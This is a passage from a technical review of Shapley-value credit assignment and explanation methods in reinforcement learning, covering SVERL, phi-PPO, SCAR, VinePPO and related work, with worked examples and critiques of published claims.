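With no features visible, the agent needs seven attempts on average before it goes east, and then three more moves to the goal. The column gets a credit of (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and the row gets (4 + 0)/2 = 2.

In state 2, the row has a credit of −1/6. An agent that sees only that it is in the bottom row may be in state 1, so it goes east more often than it would with no information, and in state 2 that wastes a move. Knowing the row is harmful only when the agent can't see the column, but the Shapley value includes that case.

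### What the information was worth

SVERL's outcome credits can differ completely from the action credits in earlier sections. In the two-choice example, suppose the agent always knows which step it is on, so the only feature to hide at the second step is the record of x1. The table compares two successful episodes, using the agent's own policy as the baseline for action credit. In the first, the reward requires two 1s and the agent chooses at random. In the second, the reward requires two different choices, and the agent picks x1 at random and then always picks the opposite.

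| Credit | Random agent, two 1s needed | Agent that picks the opposite, different choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Shapley value of x1 | 3/8 | 0 |
| Counterfactual Shapley value of x2 | 3/8 | 0 |
| Record of x1, for behaviour | 0 | +1/2 |
| Record of x1, for the outcome | 0 | +1/2 |
| Record of x1, for the prediction | +1/4 | 0 |

The random agent ignores what it sees, so the information is worth nothing to it, even though its two choices earned the reward. The second agent wins every time its actions are redrawn, so no action gets credit. But it wins every time only because it can see its first choice; otherwise it would win half the time.

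SVERL also doesn't depend on what happened in a particular episode. Its outcome credit compares expected returns, so the credit for a road sign is the same whether or not the vehicle later had bad luck. Unlike the counterfactual Shapley value, SVERL therefore doesn't require an assumption about how luck carries over to actions the agent didn't take. But it can't explain why one run failed when others from the same state succeeded.

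### Features that the agent never reads

Because SVERL averages only over states that the agent visits, a feature can get credit even if the agent ignores it. Suppose the vehicle's program reads only the arrow. The distance still gets half the credit because it also predicts the turn. On this route, the sign shows 10 miles whenever the arrow points right and 2 miles whenever it points left.

SHAP's usual method draws the hidden features independently of the visible ones. The distance then correctly gets no credit, but the calculation requires the vehicle's response to a sign with an arrow to the right and a distance of 2 miles, which it never meets. Beechey and colleagues prefer to average over real states, since an agent's response to an impossible one may be meaningless. They warn that the resulting credits are statistical and don't reveal causal mechanisms or the agent's internal reasoning.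 This is a serious limitation for someone who wants to know whether the vehicle would still turn correctly if vandals changed the distance on the sign.

Averaging a feature's credits does not measure its overall importance. Beechey and colleagues prove that every feature's behaviour credits and prediction credits each average exactly 0 over all the states an agent visits, because each credit measures a departure from the average and these departures cancel. Outcome credits need not cancel. The 2023 paper also has a global version of SVERL, which hides features in every state at once.

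It is also easy to invent an explanation for the credits. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues explained why the vertical coordinate of a simulated taxi contributed more to its performance than the horizontal one. Two years later, they reported that they had accidentally swapped the two values. Their explanation had considered only some of the coalitions.

### Approximating SVERL with neural networks

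An exact SVERL calculation has to average over all the states for every subset of the features. Beechey and colleagues did this for 4 × 4 Minesweeper, which has 16 features and about 175,000 states, and describe that as close to the limit for exact calculation.

Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the calculation with neural networks that learn the answers for all states together. Their method, FastSVERL, explains behaviour in two stages:

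1. The first network receives a state with some features hidden and tries to predict the probability that the agent, seeing everything, would take a given action. It can't tell apart states that differ only in the hidden features. The prediction with the lowest squared error is then the average over those states, which is the characteristic function.
2. The second network outputs a credit φᵢ for every feature. Training draws random coalitions and minimizes ( v(C) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ )², where the sum runs over the features in C. With suitable weights for coalitions of different sizes, the best solution is the Shapley values. KernelSHAP solves the same regression separately for each input.

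A final correction divides any remaining error equally among the features so that the credits add up to the total. This restores efficiency but violates the null-player axiom, because an irrelevant feature also gets a share of the error.

Beechey and Şimşek train a third network for outcomes, because hiding features in a state changes the policy and therefore the expected return. This single value network takes the state and the coalition as extra inputs, which avoids solving a separate learning problem for every pair of a state and a coalition.

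On a small version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, where exact answers are available for comparison, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the behaviour function, the outcome function and the outcome credits. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which would matter little for the outcome credits of 2.5 in the road-sign example but quite a lot for the behaviour credits of 0.25. Errors also carry over from one network to the next, so the credits were less accurate when the earlier networks were approximate.

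On larger problems, the amount of training needed grew mainly with the number of states, and adding features made little difference if that number stayed the same. However, it did not rise noticeably with size across versions of Mastermind with 24, 30 and 36 features, the largest of which has at least 280 billion states. The first network needed 1.1 to 1.3 million training updates and the second needed 0.7 to 0.8 million. Nobody can calculate the exact credits for these games, so the results show only that training converged. The second network's training error measures how well it fits the first network's output, which may itself be wrong.

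Beechey and Şimşek also tried leaving out the first network. Each time the second network requires v(C), they draw one visited state that matches the visible features and use the agent's action probability there. This estimate is noisy but correct on average. In the small game, this method halved the total training time and was as accurate as using exact values of v(C).

If the agent is still learning, its explanations have to change with it. When the explanation networks were updated only once or twice per policy update, their errors rose sharply as the agent improved. With ten or fifty updates per policy update, the errors stayed fairly low.

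### An effect that passes through agents and states

SVERL assigns credit to the features of a single state. When an action affects an outcome many steps later, one may also want to know which later states and agents the effect passed through. A doctor's decision, for instance, changes both the patient's condition and what the rest of the team does next. Triantafyllou and colleagues separate the effect that passes through later states from the effect that passes through other agents' actions.

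They start from an episode with a recorded outcome Y_old and ask what the outcome, Y_new, would have been had one agent taken a different action at some step. The total counterfactual effect is Y_new − Y_old, averaged over the noise values that fit the record. It is positive if the alternative would have been better, so its sign is opposite to that of Li and colleagues' credit.

Now imagine a mixed episode. The agent takes its recorded action, but from the next step on everyone acts as they would have acted after the alternative. If the mixed episode has the outcome Y_mix, then

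Y_new − Y_old = ( Y_mix − Y_old ) + ( Y_new − Y_mix )

The first bracket is the total agent-specific effect, which passes only through the later actions. The second bracket is the part that passes through the state transitions. Triantafyllou and colleagues call its negative the reverse state-specific effect.

Shapley values divide the first part among the agents. For each coalition of agents, the calculation replaces the members' later actions with the ones they would have taken after the alternative, while all other agents repeat their recorded actions.

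For the second part, they adapt a measure called the intrinsic causal contribution. Let D be Y_mix − Y_new. Its exact value is uncertain because the record doesn't reveal all the noise. The share of the state at step k is the fraction of that uncertainty that disappears when one learns the noise at step k, including the randomness in the actions taken there:

shareₖ = ( E[ Var(D | noise before k) ] − E[ Var(D | noise up to and including k) ] ) / Var(D)

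Every term in the formula is also conditional on the record. The states follow one another in time, so there is only one natural order in which to learn the noise, and the method doesn't average over orders. The shares add up to 1 unless Var(D) is 0, as it is in a fully deterministic environment with deterministic agents. In that case, the formula can't divide this part any further.

The split between agents and states depends on a choice of order. Suppose that in the two-choice example a second agent chooses x2 and always copies x1. Both choices were 0, so there was no reward. Had x1 been 1, x2 would also have been 1 and the reward would have been 1, so the total effect is 1. In the mixed episode, x1 is 0 and x2 is 1, and there is no reward. The second agent's share is therefore 0 and the state's share is 1.

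The mixed episode could instead combine the alternative first action with the recorded second one. It would also earn nothing, but the second agent would then get credit for the whole effect. Both results are all-or-nothing because the reward requires both changes. Averaging over the two orders, as the Shapley value does, would assign half of the effect to each. Triantafyllou and colleagues average over orders among the agents but not between the agents and the states.

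### The sepsis case

The main example is a simulated patient with sepsis in intensive care. At each step an AI system recommends one of eight treatments, and a clinician accepts it or chooses another. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier, but it failed in the recorded episode.

At step 10 the clinician had accepted the AI's recommendation. Triantafyllou and colleagues estimate that if the clinician had overridden it and given vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, instead of mechanical ventilation, treatment would have succeeded with a probability of 82 percent. The total effect of 0.82 divides as follows:

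| What carries the effect | Size | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's later recommendations | 0.22 | 26.5% |
| The clinician's later actions | 0.16 | 19.1% |
| The patient's condition | 0.45 | 54.4% |

The first two rows make up the agents' part, 0.374 or 45.6 percent. The state at step 13 got by far the largest share of the patient's part. Learning what that state would have been would remove nearly all the uncertainty about the size of the patient's part.

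Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using the split to assign blame. A clinician can be expected to foresee how a treatment affects the patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI system will react to the override. Without the AI's share, the clinician bears 73.5 percent of the blame for the decision at step 10.

The reported decimals are more precise than the method supports. The experiments sampled 100 counterfactual episodes, so the 82 percent has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The split also depends on which mixed episode one uses, and the other one might give the clinician a different share of the blame for the same decision. The counterfactuals also assume noise monotonicity.

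In a larger test on 600 generated episodes that ended in failure, changing any one of 8,728 actions would have raised the probability of success by at least 0.8. The effects measured through the clinician alone and through the AI alone generally don't add up to the effect through both, and the discrepancy was as large as 95 percent. The Shapley values do add up, but they would do so even if they described what happened poorly.

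A better check was to vary how far the clinician trusted the AI. As trust rose, the clinician's share of the effect fell, and it reached 0 when the clinician never overrode a recommendation. This is as expected, since a clinician who never overrides the AI can't pass on an effect.

The analysis covered 437 of the changed actions, those for which the states' share of the credit was large enough and uncertain enough to divide among individual states. In most of these cases, a few states received nearly all of that share.

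### A language model that gives instructions

In a second study, a language model directs two simpler agents, or actors, around a grid. The actors fetch coloured objects and deliver them for a reward. They receive random penalties for crossing coloured cells on the way, but the penalties are much smaller for an actor whose object matches the cell's colour.

In the recorded episode, both actors fetched pink objects and the total reward was 183.2. Triantafyllou and colleagues then changed one action so that the second actor picked up a green object against its instructions. The language model responded by sending that actor to the green delivery point. The green object is worth 150 and the pink one 180, but penalties on the green route average 40 for an actor carrying green, while the second actor had incurred 100 on the pink route. The new episode is also two steps shorter, so the change increases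 the undiscounted total reward by about 31 on average.

The parts of this effect are hard to interpret separately because changing either the object or the route alone makes the outcome worse, and only changing both improves it. In the mixed episode, the actor still carries the pink object but takes the green route, where the penalties now average 160. The agents' part of the effect is therefore negative, and the state part is positive and larger. In the other mixed episode, the actor carries the green object along the pink route, and each of its four recorded penalties rises from 25 to 70.

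The second actor received the agents' entire share of the effect. The first actor got nothing because it didn't change its behaviour. The language model issued a new instruction but also got nothing, because instructions have no effect on the grid once the calculation has fixed the actors' moves. When the researchers changed the language model's instruction instead of the actor's choice, the total effect was the same, but all of it passed through the second actor's later actions. Under this method, an agent that only gives instructions can never get a share, however closely the others follow them. The method would therefore be a poor way to divide responsibility between a manager and staff who carry out the manager's orders.

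The state part went to the four states in which the second actor crossed green cells, with smaller shares for later cells. The average penalty is the same in all four, but the earlier penalties vary more, and the formula divides the effect according to how much uncertainty each state contributes. In an extreme case, an alternative action would certainly have gained 10 at one step and would have gained or lost 1 at random at the next. All the uncertainty then comes from the second step, so the formula gives the whole effect of 10 to the state at that step and nothing to the state where the gain of 10 occurred.

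### Dividing a team's reward

In both studies, the agents' policies were already fixed. Researchers also use Shapley values to train teams. When a team gets a single reward at the end of an episode, the training algorithm has to divide it both among the time steps and among the agents.

*STAS*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, uses one model to divide credit across both time steps and agents. Its first network processes the episode in time order. Its second estimates how much each agent adds to a coalition of teammates at each step, using a mask to hide everyone outside the coalition. The method averages these estimates over a random sample of coalitions. Training adjusts the estimates until the credits, summed over all agents and steps, match the team's return. Each agent then learns from its own credits as if they were rewards.

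Chen and colleagues tested STAS on a game in which Alice must fetch the key to Bob's door before Bob can fetch the key to hers, and both then go to a treasure. They report that STAS beat all the other methods they tried on this game and on standard team tasks.

But as with GRD's hidden rewards, many divisions add up to the same total, so a good fit doesn't show that the network has learned true marginal contributions. Chen and colleagues say only that they believe the masking preserves this property.

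Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *A Causality-Inspired Spatial-Temporal Return Decomposition Approach for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that STAS assumes the team's reward is the sum of the individual rewards. They give the example of a medic in a team game, whose help may be essential to the attackers without adding a separate amount to the score. Their method, CAST, lets the team's reward be a nonlinear mixture of individual rewards and learns which parts of the state affect each agent's reward. It is not a Shapley method. They report state-of-the-art results on standard team tasks.

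The objection is partly misdirected, because true Shapley values add up to the total even when the players depend on each other completely. For example, if the team wins only when both the medic and an attacker play, each gets half the credit. The assumption is restrictive only if each agent's reward must depend on its own action alone, as it does in CAST's model before the mixing step.

CAST's flexibility also has a drawback. Zhang and colleagues prove that data can determine the individual rewards only up to an unknown transformation, such as a logarithm. They argue that this doesn't matter for training as long as larger rewards stay larger, which is true for a single decision but not when rewards add up over time. Suppose one plan earns an agent 0 and then 9, and another earns 4 and then 4. The first plan is better because its total is 9 rather than 8. If the method recovers the square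 roots of these rewards instead, the totals are 3 and 4, and the agent learns the wrong plan.

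## What the choice of credit does to learning

A credit assignment method that takes more computation is worth using in training only if it helps the agent learn faster or reach a better policy. Li and colleagues give three reasons why counterfactual Shapley values should speed up learning, each of which depends on a condition that is easy to overlook.

### Few relevant actions, shared noise and delayed rewards

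Often only a few actions matter. REINFORCE adds up one term per action, and every term contains the return. If one action in a hundred matters, the other 99 terms average out over many episodes, but they add noise to each update. An irrelevant action has an exact Shapley value of 0, so its term disappears when that value replaces the return. Li and colleagues show that if k of T actions matter, the variance of the update falls to roughly k/T of its former size, provided the remaining terms are nearly uncorrelated.

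This argument requires exact credits, which aren't available during training. With one replay per episode, the estimator uses the same change in return for every action. Suppose a replay of a 100-step episode replaces 50 actions and loses a reward of 1. The estimator then gives each replaced action a credit of about +2.9 and each of the others about −2.9, whether or not the action mattered. For irrelevant actions, these errors cancel only over many replays.

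Comparing two runs can also remove the effect of luck. If the two returns each have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is 0 when luck affects both runs equally. The replay must therefore keep the recorded luck, which the published rules did not do in the Coin Flip example.

Finally, when rewards come late, replays can credit the first action after a single episode, while TD(0) needs about as many episodes as there are steps. Li and colleagues acknowledge that multi-step returns and eligibility traces reduce this delay. REINFORCE and GAE with λ = 1 also credit the first action after one episode, but they credit every irrelevant action along with it.

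They expect the largest gains when all three conditions hold, and little gain when most actions matter, the environment is deterministic or rewards are immediate.

### Does the average update stay the same?

Faster learning is useful only if the agent still learns the right thing. Li and colleagues state that replacing the return with Shapley credits leaves the average policy-gradient update unchanged, for any baseline policy:

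E[ Σ φₜ ∇log π(xₜ | sₜ) ] = E[ G Σ ∇log π(xₜ | sₜ) ]

The term ∇log π(xₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which the policy's parameters must move to make the chosen action more likely.

We can check this with the two-choice example, where the reward is 1 if both choices are 1. Each state has its own number θ, called a logit, which sets the probability of choosing 1 to π(1) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The policy is uniform, so each of the four episodes has probability 1/4, and ∇log π is +1/2 when the agent chooses 1 and −1/2 when it chooses 0.

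With returns, only the successful episode counts. It contributes 1/4 × 1 × 1/2 = 1/8 to the logit for the first choice and 1/8 to the logit for the second choice after x1 = 1. With Shapley credits, the second choice gets +3/8 when it is 1 and −3/8 when it is 0, so its average update is 1/4 × (3/16 + 3/16) = 3/32. The full comparison is:

| Logit | True gradient | Average update with Shapley credit |
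|---|---|---|
| First choice | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Second choice after x1 = 1 | 1/8 | 3/32 |
| Second choice after x1 = 0 | 0 | 0 |

The claim is therefore false. The proof is wrong because it replaces a sum of products with a product of sums. An episode's credits add up to G minus the return of a replay with every action redrawn. The replay's return does not depend on the recorded choices, so (Σ φₜ)(Σ ∇log π) has the correct average. But the update multiplies each action's credit only by that action's own gradient term, while the product of sums also includes the credit of x1 times the gradient term of x2. After x1 = 1, the credit of x1 is 3/8 if x2 = 1 and 1/8 if x2 = 0, so this cross term averages 1/4 × (3/16 − 1/16) = 1/32, which is the missing amount.

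Other baselines can make the difference larger. If the baseline policy always chooses 0, only the choices in the successful episode get any credit, 1/2 each, and both average updates are 1/16 instead of 1/8.

With a self-baseline, the damage is limited when each state has its own parameters. The probability that a replay is still on track (3/4 for the second choice) then shrinks the average update for that state but doesn't change its direction. A small enough step therefore still improves the policy, although the agent may learn late choices slowly.

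A neural network uses the same parameters in many states, so the relative sizes of the updates matter. Suppose that a single probability p governs both choices in the example, and that the agent also earns 0.9 for choosing x1 = 0. The expected return is

p² + 0.9 (1 − p)

At p = 1/2, the first choice's part of the gradient pushes p down and the second's pushes it up. The true gradient in the shared logit is +0.025, so p rises, eventually to 1, where the return is 1. Shapley credit shrinks only the second choice's part, which makes the total −0.00625, so p falls towards 0, where the return is 0.9. With shared parameters, Shapley credit can therefore lead an agent to a worse policy even when the credits are exact and the agent has unlimited episodes.

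Li and colleagues also state that the policy with the highest expected total credit is the policy with the highest expected return. This is correct for a fixed baseline policy, because the agent's choices can't affect the difference between the total credit and the return. With a self-baseline, the baseline improves along with the agent, and the expected total is 0 for every policy, so learning depends entirely on how the credit is distributed within episodes.

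### Training with φ-PPO

Li and colleagues build Shapley credit into PPO, which limits how far each update can change the policy. Their version, φ-PPO, replays each episode with a random coalition of actions replaced and estimates a credit for every action. It then uses the credits as rewards to compute advantages with GAE. It divides the advantages by their standard deviation but doesn't subtract their average, so that a credit of 0 stays 0.

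If credits are treated as rewards, an action's advantage also includes the credits of later actions. With a self-baseline and exact credits, those later credits average 0 whatever the agent did before, so they add only noise. The missing 1/32 is part of an earlier action's credit, so including later credits doesn't recover it.

The algorithm stores old episodes and revisits the stretches with the largest credits most often. The usual scheme, prioritized experience replay, revisits steps with large TD errors instead. Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with the video game Pong. While the ball is moving away from the agent's paddle, the agent's actions don't matter, but the TD error may still be large because the value estimates are poor. However, the algorithm bases its priorities on squared credit estimates, whose errors don't cancel, so with one replay per episode, irrelevant actions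 can still get high priority.

They tested φ-PPO on three small tasks with discrete states:

| Task | Steps | Choices that matter | Runs per setting | Replays per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | 100 | The first | 1,000 | 1 |
| SkillLuck | 100 | The first and, on one branch, the last | 50 | 1 |
| Combinatorial Lock | 5 to 25 | All | 20 | 16 |

A run succeeded if the agent chose the best action with probability above 0.9 in every state where the choice mattered, for 200 episodes in a row.

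In Fork, the right first action adds 1 to the final reward, and every reward includes random noise with a standard deviation of 10. φ-PPO succeeded in 100 percent of runs, REINFORCE in about 58 percent and PPO in about 5 percent. Li and colleagues explain that REINFORCE's policy drifted at random and, with only two actions available, ended up at the right one roughly half the time. φ-PPO needed about a quarter as many episodes as PPO, but the replay doubles the number of steps in each episode, so it needed about half as much simulation in total.

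In SkillLuck, the task described earlier, the first action leads to a skill branch or a luck branch. Li and colleagues used it to compare φ-PPO with PPO, REINFORCE and eight other credit assignment methods, including HCA, CCA, COCOA and RUDDER. Without added noise, several of these matched or beat φ-PPO, whose performance suffered because it had only one replay per episode. When every reward included noise with a standard deviation of 3, φ-PPO did better than all of them, and PPO and REINFORCE failed.

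The noise in these tasks is much larger than the effect of the first action. In Fork, the discounted return has a standard deviation of about 66, and the right first action raises the average return by 0.37. In SkillLuck with noise, the standard deviation is about 29, and the skill branch is better by at most 0.45. If an agent split its budget of 3,000 episodes equally between the SkillLuck branches, the difference in average returns would have a standard error of about 1, more than twice the true difference.

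The published replay rules don't explain how φ-PPO overcomes this. The two first actions lead to different states in SkillLuck, and they must do so in Fork too, because the final reward depends on the first action. A replay that changes the first action therefore never returns to the recorded path, and it draws fresh noise for all later rewards. In Fork, the difference between the two returns would have a standard deviation of about 93, higher than that of the return alone.

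But Li and colleagues also write that both runs share "common random numbers". If their program reuses the noise even off the recorded path, the noise cancels almost completely, which would explain the results. The experiments would also rest on the assumption that the noise is the same whatever the agent does, which is the opposite of the independence assumption behind the rules. In that case, the success mainly shows how useful it is to rerun an episode with the same noise, which none of the other methods could do.

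Combinatorial Lock tests delayed reward. At every step the agent can continue towards a final reward of 1 or stop for an immediate reward worth half the discounted value of the final one. Every run began with one perfect episode in storage, so the agents didn't have to discover the final reward themselves. Only φ-PPO still worked on chains longer than 10 steps, and every baseline collapsed by 15. The number of episodes φ-PPO needed stayed roughly constant as the chain grew, as expected from the argument about delay.

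This success depended on the stored episodes as well as the credits. φ-PPO failed without prioritized storage because unsuccessful episodes diluted the perfect one, and PPO failed even with the same storage scheme. Replaying each episode 16 times also increases the simulation for a 25-step episode from 25 steps to 425, and Li and colleagues report that φ-PPO does better by number of episodes but not by total simulation. Its performance got worse on the longest chains because a replay that changes any action usually loses the reward, and so gives little information about which actions mattered.

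### One reward for a long text

Language models have a much larger credit assignment problem. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. In training, the reward usually comes at the end, either from a check of the final answer or from a reward model, a network trained to score texts as people would.

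GRPO, a common algorithm, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives every token in an answer the same credit, which is that answer's reward minus the group's average. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* considers this workable for short answers but increasingly uninformative for longer ones. A solution to a hard math problem can run to 30,000 tokens. An agent that uses tools may take a hundred turns and produce several hundred thousand tokens, and one wrong tool call at turn 3 then lowers the credit of dozens of correct actions after it. Agents trained this way can fall into what the survey calls an "echo trap", repeating the same safe actions.

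On the other hand, text is easy to replay, because feeding a language model the beginning of its answer restores an earlier state. Appending a given token to that state also always produces the same next state. This removes two of the main obstacles to counterfactual credit, at least until the model starts using tools.

### Shapley values for parts of an answer

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the reward model's score among the parts of an answer. These parts are the players, and they are tokens in short answers, phrases in medium-length ones and sentences in long ones. To score a coalition, *SCAR* keeps the parts in it and replaces the others with blank spaces. The coalition's worth is the reward model's score for what is left. The model being trained then receives each part's Shapley value as a reward at the end of that part.

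In one example, GPT-2 continues "While some scenes were" with a sentence about scenes that were "initially disturbing to sit through" but contributed to a moving story. The word "moving" gets a credit of +4.0, while "disturbing to sit through" gets −3.2 in total. An older method, Attention-Based Credit, divides the score in proportion to the reward model's attention to each token, so it can't give negative credit. Here it gave a large share to the final full stop.

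SCAR uses a blank as its baseline rather than a policy, so it measures how the score changes when a phrase is missing. Li and colleagues instead use replays to estimate what the agent would otherwise have done. Cao and colleagues say that ideally the model would rewrite everything outside the coalition of kept phrases, and that blanks are a practical approximation. The credits therefore depend on how a reward model scores text with missing phrases, which was rare in its training data. Cao and colleagues also note that SCAR may not suit checkers that score only the final answer, as in mathematics.

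They tested SCAR on three tasks with five training runs each. These are the average scores from the reward models on new prompts:

| Task | Model | Reward at the end only | Equal share for every token | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-2 small | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Following instructions | OpenLLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

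The equal split beat the single final reward on two of the three tasks, so part of the benefit of dividing a reward can evidently come from delivering it earlier, regardless of how it is divided. SCAR's further gain over the equal split is better evidence that the way the reward is divided matters.

A higher score from the reward model doesn't guarantee a better text, so Cao and colleagues also used other language models to compare the outputs. These models rated SCAR's summaries above those from ordinary training in 61.2 percent of cases, and its answers to instructions in 56.3 percent. The second figure is only modestly above the 50 percent expected from equally good answers.

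SCAR approximates each part's Shapley value with an Owen value, which arranges the parts in nested groups and treats each group other than the part's own as either wholly present or wholly absent. For N parts, the number of scores needed from the reward model then grows with N² instead of 2^N. On the summaries, crediting individual tokens still took so long that training made less progress per hour of computing than with Attention-Based Credit. Crediting phrases did better than all the alternatives in the same computing time, though the comparison used one run per method.

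Cao and colleagues prove that SCAR leaves the best policy unchanged, because the credits for an answer's parts add up to its original score. But PPO credits a token only with rewards that come after it. This is harmless when later actions can't change earlier rewards, but the Shapley credit of the first sentence depends on the sentences that follow. The update for those later sentences leaves out their effect on the earlier credit, just as the update in the two-choice example left out the 1/32. The updates therefore may not follow the objective's gradient, even though the objective is correct. Mixing in some of the original final reward, which SCAR allows, reduces the problem.

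### Finishing the answer again

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, use resampling instead of removal. They divide a mathematical solution into reasoning steps. At the start of each step, the model writes nine new endings from that point, and the share of them that reach the right answer is the estimate of V. The credit for a step is the change in this estimate:

Â = r + V̂(after the step) − V̂(before the step)

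The discount factor is 1, and the reward r is 0 until the last step. *From Reasoning to Agentic* gives a different formula, the final reward minus the value before the step. That formula would also credit the step for everything that comes later.

The formula thus credits each reasoning step in time order, with the model's own policy as the baseline. Because adding text is deterministic, it gives the true advantage apart from sampling error. That error is considerable, with a standard error of 0.24 in the estimated credit when the chance of success is about 50 percent both before and after a step. The errors average out over many solutions, so the updates are unbiased even with one ending.

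PPO normally estimates V with a neural network, and Kazemnejad and colleagues found that its estimates were poor. They sampled five possible next steps from the same point, used 256 endings per step to determine which was best, and checked whether the network's estimates identified that step. For most of training, the estimates did hardly better than guessing. Their errors also grew towards the end of a solution, perhaps because later steps resemble the training data less.

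With nine endings, 70 to 90 percent of the estimates were within 0.05 of the standard, compared with at most 65 percent of the network's. Most of these accurate estimates must come from points where the outcome is already nearly certain, because an average of nine endings can't fall within 0.05 of one half. This fits another of the paper's findings, that most reasoning steps hardly change the chance of success.

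The VinePPO experiments used models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and three other methods with both models on both sets, and its lead was larger on MATH. PPO and VinePPO used the same settings, which the researchers had tuned for PPO, and differed only in how they estimated V. The comparison is therefore unusually direct evidence that better credit assignment improves training.

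Writing all those endings makes a round of training up to five times slower for the smaller model and twice as slow for the larger one. But VinePPO needed fewer rounds to match PPO's best accuracy:

| Model | Training steps, compared with PPO | Time, compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion parameters | 9 times fewer | 3.0 times less |
| 7 billion parameters | 2.8 times fewer | 1.51 times less |

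It also saves the 112 gigabytes of memory that a value network for the larger model requires. Using nine endings instead of one or three slowed each round but made training faster overall.

### Agents that use tools

Resampling becomes harder once a model searches the web, runs code or edits files, because feeding the text back to the model doesn't undo what the tools did. Restoring the whole environment can take minutes. Several methods from 2026 therefore estimate credit without rerunning anything.

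*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adapts HCA, which compares the probability of an action before and after the outcome is known. Its method, HCAPO, assigns credit to each of the agent's steps and uses the probability that the policy originally gave the action as the baseline. Instead of training a classifier to estimate the hindsight probability, HCAPO runs the agent's language model once more with the outcome included, as *GraphHCA* (2026) describes. This pass is the only extra computation, since HCAPO needs no value network or new episodes. The HCAPO paper reports that the refined step values reduce GRPO's credit problems.

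The resulting number may not be a true hindsight probability. Hindsight probabilities, averaged over all outcomes, must equal the policy's own probability. In the two-choice example, x1 = 1 has a hindsight probability of 1 after success and 1/3 after failure, and the average is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, which is the policy's probability. A language model's answers may not follow this rule. If the model tends to assign every action a higher probability when it is given the ending, all the ratios will be too high.

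*From Reasoning to Agentic* classifies such scores as relative to the model that produces them, and recommends comparing them with real reruns from a restored state. It argues that a text log may not even be enough to determine whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a factor missing from the log makes the agent use tool A half the time and tool B the other half, and the agent always succeeds. Tool A might always work, while B would have failed whenever the agent used A. Or B might always work, while A would have failed whenever the agent used B. The log is the same in both cases, but using A instead of B raises the average chance of success by 1/2 in the first and lowers it by 1/2 in the second.

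Shapley values are also used in teams of language models. A method called SHARP treats the agents as the players. Each agent learns from the team's reward, an estimate of its own marginal contribution over sampled coalitions, and a separate score for its tool use. *From Reasoning to Agentic* cites average improvements of 23.7 percent over single-agent baselines and 14.1 percent over multi-agent ones. These figures don't isolate the effect of the Shapley estimate, because SHARP combines it with the other two signals.

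The computing power used for finer credit could instead run more episodes with crude credit. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* finds no paper that systematically determines which is better, and conjectures that finer credit helps more as episodes get longer. VinePPO's shorter training times support finer credit for mathematics, but there the model can return to any earlier step with almost no extra computation. Many of the other comparisons also rest on weak evidence, since only 10 of the 42 papers the survey examined in detail reported results from repeated training runs.

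## How to check an explanation built from credit

An agent that learns from bad credit usually performs badly, and somebody notices. Explanations lack this check, and credits for a single episode can look convincing when they are wrong. Beechey and colleagues found this when they gave plausible reasons for two taxi credits that they had accidentally swapped.

An explanation built from credit can make four claims, and each needs its own test:

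| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The numbers fit their definition | Compare them with an exact calculation, and check that they add up to the total |
| They are true of the environment | Build a task with known causes, or replay the episode with an action changed |
| They are true of the agent | Alter what the agent sees and watch its behaviour, or randomize its network and see whether the explanation changes |
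| They help people | Ask people to predict what the agent will do or why it failed |

An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. In the gridworld where the agent always goes north, a credit of −0.5 for the row is the correct Shapley value of the predicted return, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that seeing the row hurts the agent.

### Do the numbers fit their definition?

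The most direct test is to compare the estimated credits with exact ones, calculated by going through every coalition. Beechey and Şimşek did this for their neural-network approximations on a version of Mastermind with 53 states. They also used the exact values to measure the effect of using old data. They trained a network to approximate the behaviour function from states that the final policy visited, from states recorded while the agent was still learning, and from the same old states weighted to resemble the final policy's. Weighting the old data reduced the error, but the error was still higher than with the final policy's own data. An explanation of a trained agent may therefore be less accurate than it looks if it relies on old logs.

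When an exact calculation takes too much computation, researchers often repeat an approximate one. Li and colleagues calculated the DoorKey credits 20 times from different samples. If the repetitions agree, there is little sampling noise, but they could all share the same error. Their bootstrapped estimator has such an error. In the two-choice example it gives 1/2 where the correct credit is 3/8, and only the exact calculation exposed this.

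Checking that the credits add up to the total is an easy but weak test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, points out that methods designed to produce the right sum pass it trivially. Beechey and Şimşek's method is one of them, because its last step spreads any remaining error equally over the features. In the successful two-choice episode, credits of 100 and −99.25 would pass, just as the Shapley values of 3/8 and 3/8 and the advantages of 1/4 and 1/2 do.

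The check is also weaker than it seems for Li and colleagues' sampling method. If a sampled coalition replaces only some of the actions, its contributions to the credits sum to zero. In the two-choice example, a replay that redraws only x1 contributes +3/4 to one credit and −3/4 to the other. The total therefore depends only on the samples that replace every action, and would be right even if all the other replays were wrong.

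A more informative check is to find a player that should get no credit. Beechey and Şimşek did this informally in a version of Mastermind with 36 features, far too many for an exact calculation. The agent had made four guesses, and the last three were enough to show that the code contained one B and three Cs. The explanation gave hardly any credit to the redundant first guess or to the rows for guesses not yet made. This is reassuring, but it covers only one state, and the correct credit may not be zero, since SVERL can also credit features that an agent ignores.

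### Are they true of the environment?

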